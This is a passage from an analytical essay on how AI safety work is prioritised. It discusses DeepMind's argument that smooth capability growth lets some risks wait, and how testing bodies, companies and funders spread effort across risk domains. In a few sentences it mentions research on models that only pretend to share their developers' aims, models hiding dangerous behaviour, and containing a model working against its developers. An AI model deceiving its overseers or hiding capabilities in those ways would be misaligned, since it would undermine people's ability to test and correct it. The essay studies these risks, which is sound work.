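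Deferral is safe only if the warning comes in time. To argue that it will, Shah and colleagues rely on what they call approximate continuity, the expectation that general capabilities will improve fairly smoothly as developers add computation, data and research effort. They can accept surprises that are not too large, too frequent or too general. They cite research in which extrapolating scores on broad benchmarks to ten times the computation gave errors of at most 20 percentage points. Narrow skills do sometimes jump, but in the research on such jumps Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct. Their two examples each involved roughly ten times as much training computation. A jump in one skill may also do little harm because a dangerous plan needs many skills at once, though this argument is weaker when the other skills are already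 in place, as in the earlier illustration with laboratory photographs.

Continuity is also less useful to outsiders than to DeepMind. Shah and colleagues claim that progress is continuous relative to computation and research effort, but expressly make no such claim about progress over time. A developer knows how much of both it has put into its next model, while a funder can track only time, and the revival on ARC-AGI-3 took about three months. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that if someone outside the company finds a technique that gets much more out of a model already on sale, users could suddenly have abilities that nobody has tested for safety.

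Goal drift shows how quickly the reasons for deferring work on a risk can weaken. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind set it aside partly because AI systems were still poor at learning new things on the spot. They cited the original ARC-AGI puzzles, although OpenAI's o3 had made its breakthrough on them four months earlier. Success at puzzles and games is not goal drift, and they had other reasons, including limits in how current models are built. But they also say that people should keep monitoring the ability to learn on the spot so that they notice when the risk becomes plausible. By that standard, the 2026 results are a reason to reassess it.

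Whether an organization can wait for a trigger depends on how long it needs to prepare. DeepMind already has safety researchers, access to its own models, and methods it chose because it could apply them quickly. A funder with no biologists would need perhaps two years to be equally prepared. Shah and colleagues say that even DeepMind would find emergency efforts after a surprise too expensive to rely on as a general strategy.

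### Where effort goes now

Most organisations that test models spread their attention. AISI tests all four risk domains. Its £66 million a year isn't broken down by domain, but its increasingly hard simulated networks in 2026 suggest that new test-building has followed growth in cyber. Its American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has tested unreleased models on both biology and hacking. OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion. The thresholds Anthropic has revised since 2025 concern weapons and automated AI research.

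With safeguards, by contrast, companies built their strongest defences first in biology, which wasn't the fastest-growing domain. The possible harm there is enormous, and companies lose few customers by refusing dangerous requests. This is closer to Karnofsky's method of spending where an ability nears a severe danger than to following growth or spreading effort.

Coefficient Giving, the largest private funder in the field, spread its money widely when it was still called Open Philanthropy. According to O'Brien and colleagues, it planned in 2025 to spend $40 million across 21 research areas, an average of about $1.9 million each. Two of the areas were experiments on models that only pretend to share their developers' aims and tests of whether models can hide dangerous behaviour. Both bear on loss of control, but the list is organised by research topic, so the total can't be split among the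 four domains. The funder had also paid for monitoring, with $25 million for tests of AI agents on realistic tasks and support for Epoch AI's work on trends and the Inverse Scaling Prize.

Companies' own research follows neither policy. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about making better use of human feedback, 24% about understanding models' internal workings, and 11% about safety tests. No paper dealt mainly with containing a model that might be working against its developers, or with risks from AI systems interacting. Human feedback also makes chatbots more useful, so companies would pay for some of that research anyway.

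Delaney and colleagues suggest that outside funders support different work from the companies, so that the field's effort is spread more widely. Their figures leave out unpublished work and predate DeepMind's 2025 plan, which makes containment its second line of defence. The advice still holds, because extra money adds least where the companies already spend most.

Experts' advice to funders also favours watching for dangerous capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues ranked the 105 areas in their survey, which ran from December 2024 to March 2025, by multiplying each area's scores for importance and likely progress. Eight of the ten highest-scoring areas are about anticipating dangerous capabilities. Six are ways of testing for them, one is forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow, and one is monitoring what AI agents do. Tests for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and tests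 for deception and persuasion each scored 20.2 out of a possible 25, and tests for hacking scored 19.1.

Only a handful of people rated each of those, so the differences are not meaningful, and only about a tenth of the 515 researchers invited took part. The survey also came before the cyber results of 2026, which might have changed some answers. Still, specialists rated persuasion tests as highly as others rated hacking tests, in the same months that single-message experiments made persuasion look close to its limit. Five of the 31 respondents who put this kind of work first added that the main obstacle was a lack of money to hire the best people.
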